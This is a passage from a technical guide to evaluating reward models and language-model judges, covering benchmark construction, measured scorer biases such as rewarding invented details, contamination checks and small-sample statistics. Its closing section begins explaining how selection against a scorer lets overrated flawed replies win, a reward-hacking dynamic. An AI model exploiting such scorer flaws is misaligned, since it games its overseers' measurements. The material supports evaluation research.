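A common response to disagreement is to drop the disputed items. For the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o label the responses, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of the four was most accurate, and dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. This gives cleaner labels but a narrower set of items, and a result on that set doesn't show how the scorer handles the disputed items, which a tutor will also encounter.

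The Claude check also shows how much the wording of a question can matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had picked the labelled answer on every item that passed the check. Yet when Malik and colleagues later tested the same model as a judge, it scored only 73.3% on factuality, probably because the judging prompt didn't ask specifically about accuracy. Labellers and the scorer's users both need to know which quality is being judged.

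### Hard pairs and simple rules

A random sample shows how a scorer does on typical cases, but it may contain few pairs in which quality and appearance conflict, so those pairs have to be built. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to build them. It matches prompts that are nearly identical in wording but need different answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. Each prompt's good answer then serves as the other's bad answer. Both answers are fluent and about equally long, so a scorer has to use the question to choose between them.

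Reward models that Shen and colleagues trained from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model chose correctly 53.6% of the time, barely better than chance. A majority vote of three people was right 82.8% of the time on a sample of 100. These models are old, but the method still works for any set of prompts. It would suit the tutor well because pupils often send in the same problem with one number changed.

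RM-Bench, a public benchmark, builds its hard pairs from style. It presents right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate versions. In an easy pair the right answer has the more elaborate style, in a normal pair the styles match, and in a hard pair the wrong answer has the more elaborate one. Liu and colleagues report these results for the two models in the apples example and for the later V2 model:

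| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, v0.2 | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| 27B, v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| 8B Llama, V2 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

When a wrong answer is better styled than a right one, both apples models do worse than chance. The 27B model's average of 67.6% does not show this, which is a good reason to report subgroup scores. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a 9B Gemma model on the same v0.2 pairs and got 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4%. These scores are close to the 27B model's, so the larger model's bias toward style probably comes from the training pairs and the Gemma base rather than from its size.

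The company should report accuracy on hard pairs separately. If it mixes 200 of them into a random sample of 400, the combined figure won't measure the scorer's accuracy on any real population of pairs.

Simple rules should be tested on every set, including sets designed to defeat them. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the labels in five public sets with predictors that used only surface features of the two responses. The predictors got 55% to 67% of the labels right, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known set of chatbot comparisons. Agreement with 70% of those votes is therefore very weak evidence that a judge relies on more than surface features.

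The first *RewardBench* describes its pairs as having "subtle, but verifiable reasons" for their labels, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Its length control kept right answers from being longer than wrong ones, so that scorers couldn't succeed by favouring length. According to Chen and colleagues, this only reversed the shortcut, and always choosing the shorter response now gets 59.7% of the pairs right. A scorer with 93% is still far above that baseline, but one with 65% is only about 5 points above it, rather than the 15 points it would be above a baseline of 50%.

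### RewardBench 2 as a worked design

RewardBench 2 puts most of these steps into practice. About 70% of its prompts are unpublished questions that real people typed into a chatbot. Malik and colleagues assembled some 3,000 good candidates and kept 1,865 after further checks. In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the scorer succeeds only if the right answer gets the highest score. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time. (The sixth domain, Ties, has many right answers and its own scoring rule.)

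The table shows how each domain gets its labels and how three Skywork models scored. The apples example used the 27B model and the successor to the 8B v0.1 model.

| Domain | Prompts | What settles the label | 8B v0.1 | 27B v0.2 | 8B Llama V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree | 69.9 | 76.7 | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks the constraint | 42.5 | 37.5 | 66.3 |
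| Mathematics | 183 | Majority answer, then a check by hand | 62.8 | 67.2 | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Written criteria, then a check by hand | 93.3 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers respond to an altered prompt | 96.2 | 91.7 | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | A check by hand | 74.1 | 81.8 | 81.2 |
| Average | 1,865 | | 73.1 | 75.3 | 84.1 |

The 27B model ranked the apples pair correctly by 9 points, but it chooses a wrong solution for about a third of the problems in the mathematics row. Those problems range from school geometry to university calculus, so many are harder than the apples problem. The 8B v0.2 model, which produced the gap of 22.875, averages 71.8 over the six domains, slightly less than its predecessor.

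The low scores for precise instructions come from the test's design. Each prompt includes a constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u", that one response meets and three break. A strong model's answer that breaks the constraint might still be better overall than a weak model's answer that meets it, so Malik and colleagues took all four responses from the same language model. They also removed constraints that made the writing worse. The four responses are therefore roughly equal in general quality, and a scorer that responds only to general quality has no basis for picking the correct one.

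The overall score gives each domain the same weight, whatever its size, so one prompt about precise instructions counts about three times as much as one from Focus. This weighting is a choice about what population of prompts the score represents. If every prompt outside Ties counted equally, the v0.1 model's average over those five domains would be 80.0 instead of 72.9. The tutoring company should probably ignore both averages and use the mathematics score.

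The V2 model still leads the ordinary reward models compared in *Skill-RM* (June 2026). Liu and colleagues also released an experimental version that scores 86.5. They made its extra training data by reversing the labels on pairs they had discarded.

A small reward model can rank familiar pairs well and still do badly on a different test. Nikulkov trained an ordinary reward model with 0.6 billion parameters on Skywork's data, and it ranked 83.9% of held-back Skywork pairs correctly. On the five RewardBench 2 domains that require picking the best of four responses, it averaged 25.7%, about what guessing would give. A score that low can indicate a faulty set-up, but the other 0.6B models in his comparison, trained by different methods, did only a little better overall.

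### What each measure of accuracy misses

Scores on RewardBench 2 run about 20 points below scores on the first RewardBench. The 8B v0.1 model, for example, fell from 92.5 to 73.1. Part of the drop comes from the format rather than from harder questions. To pick one right answer out of four, a scorer must rank it above three wrong ones. If the three comparisons are independent and the scorer gets each one right 92.5% of the time, it will pick the right answer only 79% of the time.

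So the format alone could explain up to about 13 of the 19 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because all three comparisons involve the same right answer and tend to fail together when that answer gets a low score. By the same rough conversion, 62.8% on mathematics corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 86%. Anyone comparing scorers across benchmarks should check how many answers each question has.

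Pairwise accuracy and best-of-N accuracy, the share of prompts on which the scorer gives the best response the top score, can also rank scorers differently. A third measure, rank correlation, compares the scorer's whole ordering of the responses with the true one, and runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. Take five responses to one prompt and three imaginary scorers:

| What the scorer does | Pairs right | Rank correlation | Picks the best? |
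|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the best two | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | No |
| Swaps the worst two | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Puts the best first and reverses the rest | 4 of 10 | 0 | Yes |

Neither pairwise accuracy nor Spearman's rank correlation can distinguish a scorer that swaps the best two drafts from one that swaps the worst two. Only the second gives the tutor's pupils the best draft every time. Best-of-N accuracy does distinguish them, but it gives a perfect score to any scorer that always puts the best draft first, even if it ranks the others almost entirely backwards. Picking the second-best draft also scores no better than picking the worst, so it helps to report the average quality of the chosen drafts too.

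The right measure depends on how the scorer will be used. Best-of-N accuracy suits the tutor, with N set to the number of drafts it will generate. Pairwise accuracy suits someone who only compares two responses, and it needs the fewest labels. Rank correlation needs a rating or a full ranking of every response. Testers should calculate it within each prompt and then average, because a reward model's zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. *RMGAP* (2026) reports pairwise accuracy, best-of-N accuracy and a measure of ranking consistency separately for 24 scorers, so readers don't have to infer one from another.

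None of these measures records the size of a score gap, and all of them need a rule for ties, especially when the scorer is a language model judge. Malik and colleagues award half a point when the right answer ties with one other for first place, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. A judge that rates all four answers 7 out of 10 then scores 25%, the same as guessing.

### Test questions in the training data

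A scorer may do well on a test because its training data included the questions. Skywork moved from v0.1 to v0.2 because of this concern. It removed 4,957 pairs, about 6% of the training data, that shared long runs of words with prompts in RewardBench, and advised people not to use v0.1 for results on that benchmark.

The models retrained without the overlapping pairs did slightly better on RewardBench, though they should have done worse if the overlap had inflated the original scores. The 8B model rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B model from 93.8 to 94.3. On RewardBench 2, which neither version could have been trained on, the scores fell from 73.1 to 71.8 and from 75.8 to 75.3. These changes are small enough to come from retraining alone. The overlap was in the prompts, so the original training data didn't necessarily include the test's two answers to each one. Removing the pairs was still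 the right decision, because nobody could have known that the effect was small before retraining the models.

Searching for shared runs of words is quick, but it misses paraphrases and translations. Malik and colleagues used unpublished prompts, which is safer, but the protection ends once the benchmark is public and its prompts start to circulate. A company with its own logs can do better than any public benchmark because it can draw fresh questions every term and keep them private.

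Test questions can also influence a scorer that never trains on them. If a developer trains thirty versions and uses a benchmark to choose which one to release, the chosen version's score on that benchmark will be somewhat too high. Malik and colleagues trained many reward models without tuning them to either the old or the new RewardBench. Scores on the two benchmarks matched less closely for other developers' models than for theirs, which they take as a possible sign that other developers had tuned to the old one. Liu and colleagues report that 16 of the top 20 models on the first RewardBench share one base model or have very similar training data, and that gains from about 80 to above 90 on that benchmark often came with no improvement on newer ones.

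The remedy is to split the labelled data into development and test sets before starting. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which develops written guidance for judges, uses 100 items from each of five RewardBench 2 domains for development and the remaining 1,263 for testing. This leaves only 60 test items in the precise-instructions domain, so a team that plans to split its data needs a larger set from the start.

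### Matched pairs

Even a carefully measured accuracy figure doesn't show what the scorer responds to. In an example from *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a reward model gave 1.23 to a short, correct answer about what mitochondria do and −0.92 to a long one with mistakes. The model may have rewarded correctness, brevity, or both.

Huo and colleagues train a small classifier on the reward model's internal state to predict six qualities, including correctness and verbosity. The classifier's performance shows what information the network holds, but the score may not use that information. Most of it was also there before reward training began. On the easier version of these tests, an ordinary chat model with no reward training averaged 75.2%, while reward models of the same size averaged 76% to 80%.

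Matched pairs test the score directly. The tester takes a response, changes one attribute and scores both versions. To estimate the attribute's effect, the tester subtracts the score without the attribute from the score with it and averages the differences over many prompts. If bold text changes the scores of three responses by +1.2, −0.3 and +0.6, its average effect is +0.5.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, applied this method to the 8B Llama model from the V2 series, the leader on RewardBench 2. A language model rewrote each response to add or remove the attribute. They measured several kinds of formatting on 512 varied prompts and on 64 requests for everyday how-to guides:

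| Attribute | Varied prompts | How-to guides |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| Lists | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 |

The average effect of lists seems to be zero across varied prompts, but on how-to guides it is larger than any other positive effect in the table. A tutor's replies resemble how-to guides, so the company would want to measure the effect on its own prompts rather than rely on the average.

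The method works only if the rewriting changes nothing but the attribute being tested, but adding a list to a paragraph usually changes its length and wording too. Wang and colleagues told the rewriter to make the smallest possible edit and avoided attributes that would need a major rewrite. For the final tests, they used three rewriting models from different companies. If an effect appears with all three, one model's writing habits are unlikely to be the cause.

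A positive effect isn't necessarily a fault, since numbered steps may well improve a how-to guide. Wang and colleagues therefore count an attribute as a bias only if the reward model favours it and a second scorer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the version without it. They used a language model to propose and refine candidate attributes, then tested the remaining 17 on prompts not used in the search, and ten passed.

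Strangely, on questions about politics, the reward model often gave a higher score to a response with three spaces between words instead of one. More worryingly, on questions about events that never happened, adding invented details to the answer raised its score by 2.52 points on average, while Claude preferred the invented version only 16% of the time. The same reward model scores 84.6 on RewardBench 2's factuality questions. Both results can hold because a general test may include very few questions about fictitious events.

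### Noticing changes that matter

Tests with matched pairs often check whether a scorer ignores what it should ignore. A bathroom scale that always shows 70 kilograms would pass such a test, because its reading doesn't change with the colour of the user's clothes. A valid instrument must also respond when the thing it measures changes. Psychologists call this construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

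Chen and colleagues turn this idea into two numbers for language models used as judges. Invariance is the share of harmless edits after which the judge keeps its verdict. Sensitivity is the share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes. Neither number limits the other. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while a judge that reverses its verdict after any edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both judges are useless, and both average 0.5, so the average doesn't distinguish them.

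The experiment tested whether seven language-model judges could tell when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. A harmless edit to a claim might reorder its clauses, while a meaningful one might turn "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins, or a claim that the method substantially and consistently improves performance. Human annotators decided which edits made a claim overreach. If a model had decided, the experiment would have tested language models against a language model's opinion.

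A judge that changes its verdict easily will look sensitive, so Chen and colleagues compared the judges at similar levels of invariance. They collected a graded score from each judge and chose the cut-off between verdicts themselves. At an average invariance of 0.945, sensitivity was only 0.319, meaning that the judges changed their verdict after about 5% of harmless edits and 32% of meaningful ones. They detected edits that made a claim cover more cases 12 percentage points more often than edits that made it more certain.

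This covers one kind of judgement, and a judge that misses overconfidence in a scientific claim may still spot an arithmetic mistake. The same method works for reward models, but the tester needs a threshold for what counts as a change, because a reward model's score moves a little after almost any edit. The tutoring company could make harmless edits to correct solutions, such as renaming Jane or writing "three" for "3", and set the threshold so that 95% of the resulting score changes fall below it. It could then introduce a wrong step into each solution and count how often the score falls by more than the threshold. If that happens for only 32% of the solutions, the reward model isn't ready to choose between drafts, regardless of how it scored the apple problem.

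### Scoring every one-token answer

Most of this work goes into choosing cases fairly, but when answers are very short, a tester can score every possible answer instead. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models, including both v0.2 models from the apples example, to score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 replies for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

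A spot check on this question would probably have missed a problem that is visible in the full ranking. In one small Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored 4.56 and "killers" scored −9.31, as one would hope, but "blacks" was also near the bottom, at −9.25. Across the ten models, Christian and colleagues found that references to several identity groups scored very low, possibly because developers train reward models to penalise offensive text, which often contains such words. Few people would have thought to include those words in a list of five examples.

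The rankings also differed sharply between models, even those from the same developer, and common tokens tended to score higher than they should. Because the ranking includes every reply, the researchers could not have picked replies to suit their conclusion, although they still had to pick the question.

Trying every reply is practical only for very short text. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already gives about 16 billion two-token replies, so for longer text Christian and colleagues used an automatic search for high and low scores that doesn't try every reply. A single token is also too short to contain a line of working, so a mathematics tutor still has to draw a sample.

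## How many comparisons are needed, and how sure they make us

If the tester draws pairs at random from the target population, statistics can show how far a reward model's accuracy on the sample is likely to be from its true accuracy. No formula can correct for hand-picking, because the calculation gives the same result whether the tester fixed five pairs in advance or picked the best five of twelve.

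### What a perfect score proves

If a scorer's true accuracy is p, it ranks all of n independent pairs correctly with probability pⁿ. A 95% confidence interval is a range found by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of samples. The usual two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After a perfect score, its lower limit is therefore the accuracy at which pⁿ = 0.025, which gives

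p = 0.025^(1/n)

| Pairs, all ranked correctly | Lower limit for the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 50 | 93% |
| 100 | 96% |

Five out of five is barely compatible with coin-flipping, because a coin-flip scorer has a 3% chance of getting all five right, slightly more than the 2.5% allowed at the interval's lower end. A tester who decided beforehand to look only for accuracy above chance could put the whole 5% at that end, which would raise the lower limit to 55%. Either way, the scorer might still misrank two pairs in five.

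### Why the usual error bar fails on small tests

Most published error bars come from a simpler formula. The interval is the observed accuracy a plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/N). This relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. With few results, the formula can produce nonsense. For five correct out of five, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. For 19 out of 20, it runs from 85% to 105%.

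Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulation. They drew true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, generated 80,000 artificial tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times, also fell short of 95%. Resampling five successes can only produce more successes, so the interval again runs from 100% to 100%.

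Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for the standard formula. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed accuracy, using the standard error that p itself implies, √(p(1 − p)/N). For 19 correct out of 20, it runs from 76% to 99%. The Bayesian alternative starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, updates on the results, and takes the middle 95% of the updated distribution. It did well in the simulation partly because the simulated accuracies came from the same even distribution that the method assumes. But when Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, it still generally did at least as well as the standard formula.

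For five correct out of five, the Wilson interval starts at 57% and the Bayesian one at 54%, so both exclude 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. The exact interval in the table starts at 48% and includes it. They differ because the exact interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy is, and usually more often. The other two contain it close to 95% of the time on average, but can do so less often for some accuracies. With five pairs and a scorer that guesses at random, the Wilson interval excludes the true accuracy 6.25% of the time.

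A larger comparison accompanies evalstats, a Python package that chooses statistical methods for small tests of AI systems. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated many kinds of results, including accuracies as extreme as 2% and 98%. With 15 items, the standard interval contained the true value 69% of the time and the Wilson interval 96%. With 100 items, the figures were 91% and 95%. The Wilson interval's coverage fell to 91% in its worst setting. The exact interval's coverage was always at least 95%, but the interval was about a tenth wider on average. Arawjo recommends Wilson for a single accuracy, which is sensible for routine use. When the only evidence is a handful of pairs, the exact interval's guarantee seems worth the extra width.

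On larger tests, the choice between the standard formula and Wilson's hardly matters. The 8B Llama model from Skywork's V2 series scored 66.3% on the 160 precise-instruction items that Malik and colleagues built for RewardBench 2. The standard formula gives a range of 59% to 74%, about 7 points either way, and Wilson's gives 59% to 73%. Both ranges are far above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Planning a test against chance

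An interval describes a completed test. To plan a test, the tester needs to know its power, the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size. With 30 pairs, for example, the tester might take 21 or more correct rankings as evidence of better-than-chance accuracy. A scorer that guesses at random would reach 21 2% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 75% would reach it 80% of the time, so the test has 80% power to detect that accuracy.

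| True accuracy | Pairs for 80% power against chance |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 12 |
| 75% | about 30 |
| 65% | about 85 |
| 60% | about 200 |
| 55% | about 780 |

Halving the scorer's lead over chance roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed, so a spot check can reveal an excellent scorer but not a slightly useful one. Higher power also requires more pairs. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests whether language models used as judges favour their own medical answers, needed about 114 observations for its planned 90% power to distinguish a 65% win rate from 50%.

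### Rare failures

A scorer that is right 99% of the time may still make an absurd mistake in the other 1%. If a failure occurs at rate f, then n random draws all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n random draws without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 20 draws without a failure, the failure rate could still be nearly 15%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 draws.

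Zouhar and colleagues tested the translation metric COMET by comparing the score it gave an empty line with the score it gave a real system's translation. In the version of COMET that works without a human reference translation, the empty line scored higher in 8 of 550 German-to-English cases, or 1.45%. At that rate, a tester who draws translations at random needs about 205 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. With 20, the chance is only about a quarter. Eight cases out of 550 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.8%, so the number of draws needed could be as low as 100 or as high as 400.

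The version that uses a reference failed in 1 of the 550 cases. Finding a failure that rare would take about 1,650 draws.

Anyone who thinks of empty translations can find such a fault without luck by scoring a few directly. In the reference-free version, empty German-to-English translations averaged 0.537, against 0.447 for fluent sentences unrelated to the source. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score of every empty translation to zero before averaging.

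### Comparing two scorers on the same pairs

When two scorers rank the same pairs, the pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't help to show which scorer is better. Here is an invented test with 60 pairs:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 36 | 12 |
| A wrong | 3 | 9 |

Scorer A has an accuracy of 80% and scorer B 65%. A was right on 12 of the 15 pairs that only one scorer got right. If the two were equally accurate, each of those pairs would be like a coin toss, and 15 tosses split at least that unevenly only 3.5% of the time. This calculation, the exact form of McNemar's test, can detect a difference even when the scorers' separate Wilson intervals overlap, as they do here (68% to 88% and 52% to 76%). The same test can show whether a scorer beats a simple rule such as "the longer response wins", with the rule in place of scorer B.

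Arawjo recommends a slightly less cautious form called mid-p, which counts half the probability of the exact split observed and gives 2.1% here. To estimate the size of the difference, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one to each of the two deciding counts and two to the total, then applies the usual formula. In this example the interval runs from 2 to 27 points, so A is probably better, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

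Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for paired results. Arawjo found that Bonett-Price had better coverage in the worst cases and ran much faster, and that the Bayesian method deteriorated above about 125 items. The Bayesian method draws 10,000 random guesses about the two accuracies and their correlation, then gives more weight to the guesses that fit the data. It probably deteriorates because fewer guesses fit well as the amount of data grows, so the result depends on a small number of them.

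To plan a comparison, let g be the gap in accuracy that the tester wants to detect and d the share of pairs on which exactly one scorer is right. For 80% power,

N ≈ 7.85 × (d − g²)/g²

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives an example of two systems with accuracies of 65% and 60%. If they differ on about 33% of items, the test needs 1,028 items. If they differ on only 15%, it needs about 460. Across 40 real comparisons between language models, a common formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many items as this paired calculation.

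Kotawala also describes an easy mistake. Several popular calculators give the size of each of two separate groups. A user who multiplies that number by one minus the correlation between the systems' results, to adjust for pairing, gets 515 in this example, half the correct answer.

*Our Own Jev* (2026), a paper on small models that make judgements, shows the effect of d. To have 80% power, its 111-item test needs a difference of at least about 10 points between two versions trained in the same way. Unrelated systems differ on more items, so comparing them requires a difference of 12 to 20 points.

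The RewardBench 2 result shows why the item-by-item records matter. On the 160 precise-instruction items, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.9%, about seven items behind the Skywork model. Those same two scores could come from very different records. If the models had differed on only seven items, all in Skywork's favour, the split would be fairly strong evidence, because chance would produce one that uneven only 1.6% of the time. If they had differed on 41 items, splitting 24 to 17, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 35% of the time.

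Failing to find a difference between two scorers isn't evidence that they are equal. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares ways of reducing bias in language-model judges on 400 items, and says its non-significant results should be read as "no evidence of effect at n=400". The confidence interval for the difference is more informative than whether the difference is significant. An interval from −1 to +2 points shows that the scorers are close, while one from −10 to +15 means the test was too small to show whether they are.

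### Related pairs count for less

These formulas assume that the pairs are independent, but often they aren't. If the tutoring company writes four responses to each of 50 questions and tests every pair of responses to the same question, it gets 300 pairs. But the six pairs for each question share a topic and reuse the same four responses, so a single error in how the scorer interprets the question may make it get all six wrong.

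A standard correction is to divide the number of pairs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of pairs in each group and r is how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 6 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 2.5, so the 300 pairs give about as much information as 120 independent ones.

Even a small r can greatly increase the required sample size when groups are large. Kotawala examined MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects, and compared each of the top ten language models with the next-ranked one. When all questions were treated as independent, four of the nine comparisons had too few questions for 80% power. After a correction for the grouping of questions by subject, six did. In one comparison r was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, the correction raised the required number of questions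 from 432 to 13,621.

This correction is right for a claim about exam subjects in general, of which the 14 are a sample, but it would be too severe for a claim about only those 14. The number of comparisons that fell short also depended on how Kotawala formed the groups, and ranged from five to nine.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) resamples whole groups of related pairs, because the pairs in each group share a text. This is a form of bootstrap, which Arawjo advises against for tests with fewer than 100 items. The method is compatible with that advice if there are hundreds of groups, but resampling a dozen groups is unreliable however many pairs they contain. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual adjustment to the standard error also failed on small grouped tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage. The company can avoid this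 problem by testing one random pair per question. Testing 300 questions with one pair each also provides far more information than testing 50 questions with six pairs each.

### Searching many subgroups

Reporting accuracy by subgroup is good practice, but each subgroup contains fewer pairs, so its estimate is less precise. If a scorer ranks 16 of 20 geometry pairs correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 58% to 92%. If the company checks 12 topics for unusual weakness, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm even when the scorer is equally accurate on every topic.

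The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is never less powerful, because it applies that strict threshold only to the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference) and relaxes it step by step for the others. Bonferroni moderately increases the number of items needed. For 40 comparisons, Kotawala calculates that it multiplies this number by about 2.1.

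*Our Own Jev* corrects for multiple comparisons with Holm's method, while *Judging the Judges* reports seven tests without a correction. Arawjo suggests other methods when several systems answer the same items, because the comparisons then overlap and Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. For a tester with one list of topics, the choice among these corrections makes much less difference than using one at all.

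In an experiment with real data, Arawjo measured how often a small test leads to the wrong choice. A small language model sorted 120 support tickets using each of eight prompts, and Arawjo then repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets. In 43% of the draws, the prompt that scored highest on those 20 wasn't the best on the full set. With corrections for all 28 comparisons between prompts, evalstats could rule out even the worst prompt in only 3% of the draws. With 80 tickets, it could do so in 97%.

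A company that notices a weak topic can also retest it with new pairs. The retest needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because it is a single comparison chosen before the new results came in.

### Testing whether a judge can stand in for a person

Accuracy against a set of labels doesn't show whether a language-model judge is as good as another human labeller would be, since people disagree with the majority too. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this. It requires at least three people to label a random sample of the same items, and it works as follows:

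1. Set one person aside, say Ann.
2. On each item, compare how well the judge and Ann each agree with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as Ann, and the share on which Ann did at least as well as the judge.
4. Test whether the judge's share is greater than Ann's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost of the judge.
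5. Repeat this for each person, correct for the number of tests, and pass the judge if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 when the judge would replace crowd workers and at 0.2 when it would replace experts, who cost more. A judge can therefore pass while doing somewhat worse than the people it would replace.

Suppose the judge agrees with the others better than Ann does on 20% of items, Ann does better on 15%, and they tie on the rest. With 50 items and ε = 0.1, the p-value is about 0.04. If the results for the other two people are the same, the correction for three tests requires a p-value below about 0.027, so the judge fails. With 100 items, the p-value is below 0.01 and the judge passes. With ε = 0.2, the judge would have passed with 50 items.

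The same pattern appears in the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues examined. At ε = 0.2, the best judge usually passed with fewer than 100 items, and in half the datasets with fewer than 50. At the stricter 0.1, it usually needed 100 to 150 items. In three datasets, no number of items was enough.

The important number is how many items each person rates. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people, but each rated only 10 pairs, so the test for each person had too little power to be informative. A newer alternative, *AltRA-Test* (2026), tests whether agreement among all the labels stays about as high when the model's labels are added to the human ones. It doesn't need annotators to label the same items.

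### Combining a judge with human ratings

Calderon and colleagues say that researchers can rely on a judge's labels once the judge passes the alternative annotator test, which compares it with a person one item at a time. Arawjo disagrees, and says that nobody should run statistical tests on raw judge scores, however well the judge agrees with people. Arawjo is concerned instead with averages over hundreds of items, where random mistakes largely cancel but a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, does not.

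Arawjo's real example uses 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Six language models scored every essay, and their average agreed fairly well with trained human raters on a sample, with a kappa of 0.66 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). The models' scores showed a difference between topics that chance would produce about twice in 10,000 times, but the human ratings of all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had scored essays on one topic too high and essays on another slightly too low.

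In simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, such false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically certain when a judge makes little random error.

To correct for the judge's bias, evalstats uses prediction-powered inference. For example, a judge might approve 78% of 2,000 drafts from the tutor, and people might check a random 100 of them. If the judge approves 80% of those 100 and the people approve 74%, the judge's approval rate is about 6 points too high. The corrected estimate is therefore 72%, with an interval that accounts for the uncertainty of measuring the bias on only 100 drafts. On the essays, with 30 human ratings per topic, this correction removed the false finding. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random choices of essays to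 rate, a false finding remained in 3.7% of the repeats.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, reaches much the same method from the statistics of missing data, and uses it to work out how many human ratings a study needs. Let n be the number of human ratings, N the number of judge ratings, and ρ the correlation between them. The combination is worth as much as

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

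human ratings. To match 200 human ratings with 2,000 judge ratings and ρ² = 0.7, a study needs 65 people's ratings. More judge ratings help less and less, since the human number can never fall below 200 × (1 − ρ²), or 60.

Kim argues that even a judge with modest agreement saves some human work, but Arawjo advises against using one when ρ² is below 0.2 and suggests aiming for at least 0.4. Kim's formula assumes that ρ² is known and the samples are large, whereas Arawjo simulated small samples in which the correction itself is uncertain. With 30 human ratings, 1,000 judge ratings and ρ² = 0.2, Kim's formula gives the equivalent of 37 human ratings. In the least favourable setting Arawjo simulated at that ρ², the gain was only 6%, which would make the 30 ratings equivalent to about 32. For similar reasons, evalstats reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 human ratings, and Arawjo recommends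 at least 30 for each system or condition.

Both approaches require guessing ρ² before the study begins, usually from a small pilot. If Kim's study used 65 human ratings and ρ² turned out to be 0.5 instead of 0.7, the combined data would be worth about 126 human ratings rather than 200. Kim therefore suggests planning with a deliberately low estimate of ρ².

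## Whether test accuracy predicts usefulness in training and selection

High accuracy on test pairs doesn't show that a reward model is safe to optimise against, because best-of-N selection and training both favour the responses it scores highest. A response can get a high score because it is good or because the model overrates it.

### How a rare flaw wins

Suppose 1% of the replies from the tutoring company's language model have a certain flaw, such as a confident final line that doesn't follow from the working, and the scorer badly overrates them. In a random sample of pairs, about 2% contain exactly one flawed reply. If the scorer got all of those wrong and every other pair right, its pairwise accuracy would be 98%.

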